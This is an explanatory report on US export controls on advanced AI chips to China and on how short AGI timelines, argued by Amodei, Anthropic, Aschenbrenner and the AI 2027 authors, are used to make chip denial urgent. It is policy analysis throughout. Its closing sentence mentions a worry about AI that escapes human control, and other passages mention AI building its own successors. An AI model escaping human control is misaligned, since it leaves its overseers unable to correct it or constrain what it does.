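# Short AI Timelines in the Dispute over AI Chip Export Controls

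## The chips, the export rules and the two camps

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the official reason for the restrictions, which is to keep China from using critical technology to modernise its armed forces.

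The dispute over these controls has since become a dispute about the future of AI as well. Some people who build AI expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, within about five years. This expectation is called short timelines. Some who hold it think it makes denying chips to China urgent. Others in the dispute, including Nvidia and several officials of the second Trump administration, think urgency is a reason to sell American hardware widely before rivals take the market.

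### What the chips do

An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, and building or using it requires an enormous amount of simple arithmetic on them. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that AI chips, unlike ordinary processors, do a great many of these calculations at the same time. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, first designed such chips to draw graphics for computer games.

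Developers use the chips for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by running huge quantities of data through the chips and adjusting the model's numbers a little at each step. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user's question or carry out a longer task. Training is usually limited by how fast a chip can calculate. Inference is more often limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls. A chip can therefore be good at one job and mediocre at the other, so no single performance figure measures how useful it is.

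Training a leading AI model takes a large and growing number of chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2025) estimates that the computing power used in a frontier training run (one that produces a model at or near the best available) has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, if a run needs 10,000 chips, its successor a year later needs 42,000 of the same chips to finish in the same time, and the one a year after that needs about 176,000. Better chips reduce the number needed, but not by enough to stop it rising. In June 2025 Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, held about 230,000 Nvidia chips by IFP's count. Developers also need chips for experiments that never become products, and for inference, which takes more computing power with every added user and every extra minute a model spends working on a problem.

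What matters to a developer is total computing power, usually called "compute", which is the power of each chip times the number of chips. A buyer with weaker chips can make up the difference by linking more of them together, at extra cost. IFP estimated in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory with unrestricted access to Nvidia's previous generation of chips could match an American training cluster for about 50 percent more money. If that is roughly right, withholding only the newest chip does less than it appears to, since a government can subsidise the extra cost.

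Chips are also scarce. Only a few companies can make them, and ABC News reports that factory capacity, advanced packaging and a special kind of fast memory have all lagged behind demand. Exports may therefore affect domestic supply, because a chip made for a customer in Shanghai may use capacity that could have served one in Texas.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is the government's permission for a sale that the rules otherwise forbid. Whether a seller needs a licence, and how likely it is to get one, depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the standard of review.

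BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, which includes advanced AI chips under the code 3A090. It lists chips based on their performance, measured mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines the number of calculations a chip can do per second with the length of the numbers it works on. Another measure, performance density, relates TPP to the size of the chip.

The export rules sort destinations into country groups. The chip rules refer repeatedly to Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but the rules cover chips made abroad with American technology and still apply after someone abroad builds them into a server.

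The end user is whoever will actually have the chip. BIS considers where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, not just the delivery address, so a Chinese firm's office in Singapore still counts as Chinese for this purpose. BIS also maintains an Entity List of named organisations that face stricter requirements wherever they are.

The standard of review then decides most cases in practice. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they have no default and weigh each application against set conditions. Neither standard is strictly a ban, since exporters can always apply, according to a release in BIS's *News and Updates*. But few companies spend money on an application they expect to lose. When BIS moved one class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review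 in January 2026, it predicted about 100 more applications a year from that change alone.

That January rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2026), shows how the chip, the destination and the end user together affect how officials treat an application. It covers chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. If an exporter ships such a chip from the United States to a customer in China and meets the conditions on supply, customer screening and testing, officials review the application case by case. If the exporter ships the same chip to that customer's subsidiary in a third country, the presumption of denial still applies.

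The controls reached their present form in six main steps:

- October 2022: the Biden administration required licences for exports to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020, or better.
- October 2023: BIS replaced a test based on the speed of a chip's connections with one based on performance density, and extended licensing to more countries to catch indirect shipments, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes.
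- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, which set up licensing for the whole world.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, though it kept the older controls on China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).
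- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.
- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally rescinded the diffusion rule, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out.

### The chips by name

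The H100, from 2022, belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The H200 uses the same processor with more and faster memory. The H800 and the H20 are Hopper chips that Nvidia altered for the Chinese market, each to fit the rule in force at the time. Nvidia slowed the H800's connections to other chips, which met the 2022 test but not the 2023 one. It cut the H20's processing power, and Tom's Hardware puts that chip at between 3.3 and 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work. The flagship of the next generation, Blackwell, is the B300, and the B30A is a reduced version that Nvidia proposed for China.

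The table gives each chip's processing power relative to the H20's. The ratios come from McGuire and IFP, with the B30A's taken from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*. The figures for the B300 and Huawei's chip are calculated from those ratios, so they are rougher than the rest.

| Chip | Processing power (H20 = 1) | Legal status for China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1 | Needs a licence; Washington approved limited quantities, and Chinese regulators blocked imports in 2025 |
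| H800 | about 6, with slower connections | Needs a licence since the October 2023 rule; the 2026 easing covers only models on sale in the United States |
| H100 | about 6 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| H200 | about 6, with faster memory than the H100 | Case-by-case review since January 2026; Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 |
| Blackwell B30A | over 12 | Presumption of denial |
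| Blackwell B300 | over 20 | Presumption of denial |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 5 on paper | Chinese product; BIS warns that using it may breach US rules |

Blackwell's lead is largest when it calculates in a very short number format that Hopper chips lack, but at the end of 2025 IFP knew of no frontier developer that had trained a large model in a way that took full advantage of that format. IFP also rated the H200's performance per dollar at about 70 percent of the B300's for training and close to equal for much inference.

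US approval also does not guarantee that chips reach China, because Beijing must let them in. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then said in November that it was no longer shipping them and gave no public explanation. Around 600,000 H200s were meanwhile waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

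The Chinese alternative is the Ascend line from Huawei, the telecommunications company that also leads China's AI chip design. The Ascend 910C's specifications are fairly close to those of the Hopper chips. According to IFP, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C. The gap is wider in actual use. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, found that the 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, and IFP describes the Ascend software as prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters.

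Quantity is the bigger problem for Huawei. Export controls shut it out of the best foreign factories, and separate controls on chipmaking machines hold back the factories in China. Even with deliberately generous estimates of Huawei's production, McGuire finds that its 2027 output would provide about 2 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's. A year later, Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University, put the 2027 figure at 4 percent. Both men support the controls, so their estimates call for some care, but McGuire's comparison of chip quality relies on Huawei's own published plans, in which no chip overtakes the H200 before the end of 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told NPR's Jennifer Pak in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* that Chinese chipmakers cannot yet meet demand, but that this could begin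 to change in 2027, after four years of work on substitutes for the machines they cannot buy.

### Two arguments and two questions

Advocates of denying China advanced chips argue that if AGI is only a few years away, the computing power each country holds in those years will strongly influence which country builds it first, and China cannot make enough chips of its own in time. They conclude that every advanced chip an American company sells to a Chinese developer shrinks the American lead when it matters most.

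The technology-stack argument is that American companies should sell widely and soon, because if much of the world is about to build its economy on AI, lasting influence will go to the country whose stack the world adopts. The "stack" is the layers of chips, software and models that make up an AI system. On this view, a ban gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips, and later a base from which to export them.

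Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, are the best-known advocates of the two positions. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) presents both views. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China would develop its own chip industry whatever the US government did, and that sales would only give it "a big boost" in the meantime. Huang told lawmakers in December that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build its own industry faster. He also accepted that national security requires some limits, so the two men disagree about how far those limits should go.

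Each has money at stake. Huang once valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Miller adds that Nvidia would have little bargaining power if a few American developers came to dominate AI, so it has reason to want many developers, including Chinese ones. Anthropic, one of those few American developers, competes with Chinese laboratories.

The division does not follow party lines. When Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both opened by attacking the flow of advanced chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In January, the administration's head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had defended the H200 sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

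Some critics reject a premise that both camps share, that chips are the decisive ingredient. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers can increasingly get more from the same hardware through better algorithms, and cites DeepSeek's cheap and capable models as proof. This counts against the view that a chip ban will stop Chinese AI, but less against the claim that a ban slows it, because DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, according to McGuire.

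Much of the public debate also treats two separate decisions as one: whether to sell advanced chips to China, and whether to sell them freely to everyone else. A government can make each decision independently. The Biden administration's diffusion rule kept the restrictions on China and added limits for much of the rest of the world. The Trump administration dropped the worldwide limits in May 2025, seven months before it moved to allow H200 sales in China. In July 2026 it let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there receive advanced chips without a licence, and in November it imposed new licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

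An argument that supports one of these decisions may offer little support for the other. The case for spreading American technology is easier to make in a country like Brazil, where customers can choose their supplier, than in China, where the government steers them towards domestic chips. The case for denying chips to China gives no reason to refuse a Brazilian hospital or bank, so long as Chinese developers do not get the chips or use their computing power.

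Smugglers can move chips sold to other countries into China, and Chinese companies can rent the chips where they are. Miller cites estimates that rented capacity abroad supplies a fifth of the AI computing power that Chinese technology businesses use. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has rented from data centres in Malaysia. Those data centres are an export success under the argument for selling chips abroad, but a gap in the ban under the argument for keeping chips from China. In November 2026, BIS responded by making the licence depend on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters, as well as on where the data centre is.

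## How near-term AGI is said to make chip denial urgent

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. DeepSeek had built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which it had released about a month earlier and reported training for about $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent, and the low figure raised the question of why chips should be restricted if good AI no longer takes many of them.

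Amodei replied within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the releases made the controls more important. He had already called for tighter controls in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued similarly in 2024. The DeepSeek essay is the most useful of these for examining the argument because Amodei gives dates and quantities.

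### The five premises

The essay does not set out its reasoning as a proof, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Capability rises with compute. All else equal, a developer that puts more computing power into training gets a better model.
2. Developers spend efficiency gains on stronger models, so they do not end up buying fewer chips.
3. AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
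4. Only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips.
5. A temporary lead may become a durable one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems.

To illustrate the first premise, Amodei imagines that a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. The invented numbers show a pattern in which each equal step in capability costs ten times as much as the last, so a developer with a tenth of its rival's chips is one step behind.

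The second premise is a reply to people who thought DeepSeek had made chips less important. Developers constantly find ways to get the same result from less computing power, and Amodei guesses that these savings, together with better hardware, now cut the cost of a given level of capability about fourfold a year. He thinks companies nearly always keep spending the same money and get a model that would have cost four times as much the year before, because a smarter model is worth so much more than the savings. The record supports him so far, since, by McGuire's figures, frontier training runs kept growing while efficiency improved.

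The conclusion also depends on the political judgement that the Chinese government would use such AI for military dominance and repression. Amodei says he does not want to deny China the medical and economic benefits. Shortly after the essay, he told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an American company could rent its model to Chinese researchers for drug development and block requests about weapons. Anthropic has since moved away from that idea. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the company had barred users in China and companies elsewhere with Chinese majority owners.

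### A bipolar or a unipolar world

Amodei takes it as certain that several American companies will have millions of chips by 2026 or 2027. He considers it an open question whether China will too, and describes how the world would differ in each case.

Amodei expects a bipolar world if China gets the chips. Each country would have a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he described to ChinaTalk as the equivalent of ten million people who are all Nobel-level in every field. He does not expect the balance to last, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses of AI and has the factories to turn designs into weapons. Chhabra told the Senate that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. On this view, a tie in AI favours China. Someone who thinks a tie would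 be stable, as the nuclear balance has been, has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of denying China chips.

Amodei argues that if China does not get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have such models, making the world unipolar at least for a time. They might then use AI to build still better AI and turn their head start into a lasting lead. He says it is unclear whether the unipolar world would last, but that there is "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage.

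The step from "China cannot get millions of chips" to "only America and its allies have these models" is weaker than it looks. The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* singles it out as the one thing in Amodei's essay that seems wrong. Amodei's second premise gives a reason to doubt it. If the chips needed for a given capability fall fourfold a year, and the first such AI takes 2 million chips in 2027, then the same capability takes 500,000 chips in 2028 and 125,000 in 2029. China would still get there, though later than this calculation suggests, because part of the fourfold gain comes from better hardware, which the controls withhold. By then the leaders would have moved on to something better.

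Amodei seems to accept this. He told ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years "isn't feasible" and that America should aim for two. He would spend perhaps six months of that time making sure that American systems are safe. He said that if America has no lead, opponents of any American safety law can reply that China will jump ahead, and he thinks they are right. Chip controls appeal to him partly because they widen the lead without requiring American developers to go faster.

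### Was DeepSeek-V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei argues that DeepSeek's $6 million figure does not refute the first three premises, though it appeared to. He compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that he says cost "a few $10M's" to train.

Amodei reasons that if costs fall about fourfold a year, a developer training a model about a year after Sonnet should be able to match it for a third or a quarter of the money. But he puts V3 about a factor of two behind Sonnet on the scaling curve, meaning that Sonnet's quality would have taken twice as much compute as V3's. Combining the two factors, a V3 exactly on trend would have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet. V3 cost $6 million, so it was behind the trend if Sonnet cost less than $48 million. Amodei concludes that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

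The inputs are uncertain. By Amodei's account, DeepSeek trained V3 seven to ten months after Anthropic trained Sonnet. If costs fall fourfold a year, they would have fallen by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. Doubling this for the difference in quality gives 4.5 to 6.3, so V3 would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than $27 million to $38 million. Amodei put Sonnet's cost at "a few tens of millions", which may or may not be below that, and declined to give the number. The fourfold rate is also a guess. A 2020 paper by his team estimated that algorithms alone improved about 1.68-fold a year, and at that rate V3 would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $20 million. He believes algorithms have improved faster since 2020, and the old figure leaves out hardware. The conclusion that V3 was roughly on trend therefore depends on his estimate of the trend.

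His other reply, which does not rely on that calculation, is that the $6 million covers only the final training run of one model and not the research behind it. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, which would put the company within a factor of two or three of the big American developers. DeepSeek has not confirmed the figure. If it is right, a company with many chips and very good engineers built a strong model, as one would expect if the first premise is true.

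Amodei argues that 50,000 chips in Chinese hands do not prove the controls a failure, because they were not designed to stop purchases of that size. Some of the chips were legal, and DeepSeek probably bought others before the October 2023 rule banned them. He thinks the rest, about 10,000 H100s on the reported figures, must have been smuggled, though Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the rules. A smuggler can hide $1 billion of trade, but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. He did concede that DeepSeek marked a change, since a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs.

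### Anthropic's restatement in 2026

Anthropic published a longer version of the argument on 14 May 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that it came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. Since the DeepSeek essay, Chhabra had told the Senate that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029, and asked it to keep H200-class chips from China. Trump had approved H200 sales the month Chhabra testified.

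Anthropic's *2028* (2026) dates the arrival of "transformative AI" to 2028. The company says that American and allied firms have far more compute than China, yet American models are only "at least several months" ahead. It attributes the narrow gap to Chinese developers using American chips, which they smuggle in or access through data centres abroad, and copying American models through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If Washington stops both the chip access and the distillation, Anthropic says, it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

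Two scenarios describe what follows:

- In the first, Washington has acted. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and pulling away, so China does not match that year's American releases until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and democracies use the extra time to set the rules.
- In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

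Anthropic does not explain how it converts a compute advantage into its estimate of 12 to 24 months, but Amodei's earlier figures allow a rough check. The company cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if Washington tightens the rules. At a fourfold improvement a year, a developer needs about 21 months to make up an 11-fold shortage, which is within Anthropic's range. At 1.68-fold a year, it needs more than four and a half years. The check assumes that both sides devote the same share of compute to training and know the same methods, so it shows only that 12 to 24 months is a reasonable guess on Amodei's assumptions.

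The goal is more modest in the new version. In January 2025 it was to keep China from getting such models, and now it is to delay them by a year or two. Anthropic has also changed its view of evasion, or at least its emphasis. Amodei had treated smuggling as too small to matter at the scale that counted, but in 2026 evasion is half of Anthropic's explanation for why Chinese developers are still close.

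### How a lead is supposed to compound

The 2026 version makes a stronger claim about durability. Amodei had written only that a lead might last, but Anthropic now says without qualification that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". More chips let a developer run more experiments, which produce better algorithms, which in turn get more out of every chip. Once AI models do much of the research themselves, a developer can also use more chips to run more AI researchers.

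Suppose an American developer has twice the compute of a Chinese rival, and its extra experiments let it improve efficiency fourfold a year while the rival manages threefold. Its lead in effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by efficiency, grows from 2 times to about 2.7 after one year and 3.6 after two. If both improve fourfold, the lead stays at 2. The claim that a chip advantage compounds therefore depends on the leader improving faster, and it is weakened by anything that spreads ideas to the follower, including published papers, researchers who change jobs, distillation and theft. Without the action against distillation that Anthropic has requested, the chip advantage may never compound.

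This is also why Anthropic describes a closing window. Amodei wrote in January 2026, in a passage Lockwood quotes, that AI might be one to two years from autonomously building its own next generation. If each generation then speeds up work on the next, the lead that matters is the one a country holds when the process begins. Controls imposed three years later would come too late to affect that lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats Anthropic's June 2026 report on this feedback loop as arguably the most important of that month's developments involving the company. But the report is Anthropic's account of its own progress and contains little about whether a Chinese competitor would fall behind.

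The same lead is also supposed to give developers time to be cautious. These two uses conflict, because the lead does not compound while America uses it to go slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. That is as long as the entire lead Anthropic hopes for, and two years would be four times the six months he proposed in 2025 to spend on safety.

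Amodei wants to hold China back as well. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his slowdown essay he still asks Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He also wants the democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days.

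### Where the two camps agree

Anthropic makes three requests of policymakers in *2028*:

1. Close the loopholes for smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and pay for more enforcement.
2. Restrict Chinese access to American models, and punish and deter distillation.
3. Promote exports of American AI hardware and models.

The third could have come from Nvidia, since Anthropic gives the same reason as the technology-stack argument, that American infrastructure installed now will deny Chinese companies a foothold later. Chhabra had praised the Trump administration's export programme and asked it to promote the full stack, meaning American models on American chips in American data centres. The only exception was that America should not supply China's data centres. This would suit a company that sells models, because a country that buys only the chips can run a Chinese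 model on them.

The camps mostly disagree about conditions for sales outside China, but they make opposite predictions about sales within it. Huang expects American chips to keep Huawei from growing. In Anthropic's second scenario, those chips help Huawei grow, because China could use them in its own data centres and export Huawei's.

Amodei is less favourable to exports than his company's paper. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he rejects treating AI as a matter of trade policy and proposes that a coalition of democracies share chips freely within the group and deny them to adversaries. He would admit other countries gradually, if they met the coalition's standards. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he urged caution about very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections, since their governments could seize them. His position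 fits sales to Brazil more easily than the licence-free exports to the United Arab Emirates that Washington allowed in July 2026.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, advertises a potential market of $30 trillion and is currently winning the AI race. A policy that slows its Chinese competitors and promotes American models abroad would also raise the value of those shares. This financial interest is a reason to check the premises against evidence from outside the company, though some are much easier to check than others.

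### Which premises depend on the date

The table shows what would happen to each premise if AGI were 15 years away, and what evidence would count against the premise on any timeline.

| Premise | If AGI is 15 years away | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability rises with compute | Can still hold | Larger training runs stop producing better models, or developers with far less compute keep up without copying |
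| 2. Efficiency gains go into stronger models | Can still hold | Developers buy fewer chips while their models keep improving |
| 3. Millions of chips, most likely in 2026–2027 | The date is wrong, and the number of chips may be too | Such AI runs on far fewer chips, or 2027 ends without it |
| 4. Only controls keep China from millions of chips | Fails once China can make its own | China gets millions of chips despite strict enforcement, or goes without them when Washington allows sales |
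| 5. A temporary lead may become durable | Can still hold, if the lead lasts until AI builds AI | The American lead stays flat or shrinks while AI does more and more of the research |

The argument for chip denial depends on AGI arriving before China can make enough chips for itself, so a small error in the predicted date would not weaken it much. Amodei has always hedged the date. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that continued exponential progress "is not certain", and in the ChinaTalk interview he allowed for 2030. By December 2026, half of the original window had passed and Anthropic was already writing about 2028.

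So the fourth premise depends most on short timelines. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but dismissed that span as "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would be over by 2030. In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, he says that denying China the resources for powerful AI can work for a few years at most. By his estimates, if AGI does not come until 2040, China will probably have caught up in chips by then.

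Amodei thinks short timelines make denial urgent, but he writes in another footnote that he would refuse to sell China chips even if powerful AI were much further off. In both cases, his reason is that China will build its own chips regardless, so sales cannot make it dependent. This is a claim about Chinese industrial policy, and it does not depend on when AGI arrives. People who do not share his view of Chinese industry have less reason to oppose sales if powerful AI is far off, especially if they agree with the political scientist Jeffrey Ding that wide adoption of a technology matters more than having it first.

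The word "only" in the fourth premise is too strong, because Beijing has itself held up H20 and H200 chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. But Beijing could reverse this policy within a week, so its restrictions are a poor substitute for export controls if the other premises are right.

Advocates of denial can explain any size of American lead, though the lead ought to be the best evidence on whether controls work and whether leads compound. They can attribute a wide gap to the controls and a narrow one to China getting round them. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra correctly says the right comparison is with where China would be if it had never faced controls, but nobody can observe that.

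The November 2026 rule on rented data centres will provide a fairer test, because it closes one of the loopholes that Anthropic blames. If BIS enforces the rule and Chinese developers depend on that capacity, their models should fall further behind over the following year or two. If the gap stays the same, and distillation has not increased to compensate, the case for denial will be much weaker.

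## Insider essays on AGI by 2027 and their use in Washington

The chip controls are older than the AGI argument for them, and their official military purpose does not depend on forecasts about AGI. Between June 2024 and April 2025, people who worked at AI companies or had recently left them published several essays predicting AGI, or something close to it, around 2027, and Anthropic gave much the same date in a formal submission to the White House.

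### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which it treated as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then founded an AGI investment fund, which he launched alongside a 165-page essay.

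In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that the compute used for the best models was growing about 3.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms added another 3.2-fold. At those rates, effective compute would grow tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. His own four-year projection was higher, at about 100,000-fold, which would require nearly eighteenfold growth a year.

To illustrate how growth in compute had improved models' abilities, he compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He reasoned that another four years of growth would produce a jump of the same size, resulting in models as capable as experts with doctorates. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies might then make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year, he argued,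 and superintelligence would follow by the end of the decade.

The growth in compute is real, and McGuire later estimated an even higher rate for frontier training runs, 4.2-fold a year. The school analogy is much weaker, because the growth rates don't show how many tenfold increases separate a good student from a working researcher.

Aschenbrenner saw the stakes much as Amodei did. In his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the technological advantage that let an American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. He thought a lead of months might be enough for such an advantage if AI began to improve itself quickly.

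But he doubted that chip controls could secure such a lead. China could already make chips with 7-nanometre technology, which Nvidia used for its A100, and he thought that was good enough. He estimated that China paid two to three times as much for the same performance. He thought it could afford the extra cost, because chips make up only 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre and most of an Nvidia chip's price is profit margin. He expected the largest data centres to be limited more by electricity than by chips, and China builds power capacity faster than the United States.

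He worried more about the theft of American developers' algorithmic secrets, which he considered worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. The controls, by comparison, perhaps tripled what Chinese developers paid for compute. He praised the government for pursuing the controls but called the security of AI companies "a much bigger deal".

He seems to have overestimated how quickly China could expand chip production. He acknowledged that how many chips China could make was a critical open question, but saw a reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years. By McGuire's figures, Huawei's output in 2027 will still be a tiny fraction of Nvidia's.

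### The op-ed and the submission to the White House

Two weeks before President Trump's second inauguration, the Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), an op-ed focused on chips. Amodei and Pottinger wrote that by 2027 AI would "likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners" in most fields of science and engineering. They did not explain how they arrived at that date, so readers had to rely on Amodei's authority as the head of a company building such systems.

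To argue for urgency, they wrote that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger in the decades that followed. They also quoted the chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, who had said that restrictions would leave China's chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind. If both figures are right, the whole critical period falls within the time when China cannot make comparable chips, which would not be true if AGI arrived in 2040.

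Amodei and Pottinger were most concerned about Chinese companies that used shell companies to set up data centres abroad. They proposed that data centres in countries where this might happen should get American chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help Chinese AI. The largest data centres would stay in the United States and its closest partners.

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which has similar features, within days of the op-ed. A worldwide licensing rule takes months to draft, so the op-ed can hardly have shaped it. But the op-ed did give the incoming administration a reason to keep the rule.

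Amodei was less definite elsewhere. The day after the inauguration, he told the same newspaper, "I don't know exactly when it'll come," in remarks quoted by AEI, a conservative think tank.

In March, when the White House was collecting advice for an AI action plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It made four requests on chips:

- Restrict the H20, which Nvidia could then still sell to China. The chip is weak for initial training, but it generates text quickly, and developers increasingly train models on text the models themselves generate.
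- Require countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips.
- Lower the diffusion rule's exemption for small orders, which let buyers in most countries order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without a licence.
- Give BIS more money for enforcement.

All four would make sense to someone who wanted effective controls but expected AGI in 2040. Anthropic used the date to argue that the government should act ambitiously and soon. It also raised Aschenbrenner's concern about theft, warning that a single stolen frontier model could undermine the whole system of controls.

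### Chips in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the next few years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had also worked at OpenAI. In the scenario, China holds about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power by mid-2026, through smuggling, purchases of older chips and its own production. Its best company is about six months behind. The Chinese leader then begins to nationalise AI research and gathers chips at a giant site beside a nuclear power plant.

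*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's companion piece to the scenario, explains why the American lead is so short when the United States has about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China has 15 percent. Each country's chips are spread over many companies. If China pooled two-thirds of its chips in one project, that project would have 10 percent of the world total, against 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company. The United States has five times as many chips as China, but its leading company would have at most twice as many as the Chinese project.

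AI Futures Project also answers the objection that China has more engineers. In its model, even a thousandfold increase in first-rate researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. A two- to fourfold advantage in talent would therefore make little difference.

The group concludes that, for anyone focused on the race with China, nothing matters more than enforcing the chip controls. It expects weak enforcement to leave America with a slight lead in 2027 that nearly disappears by 2030, and strong enforcement to preserve a large lead until 2035 or later. It thinks a few hundred million dollars would pay for strong enforcement, when BIS's budget was about $200 million. The group would rather the two countries stopped racing, because it worries most about AI that escapes human control.

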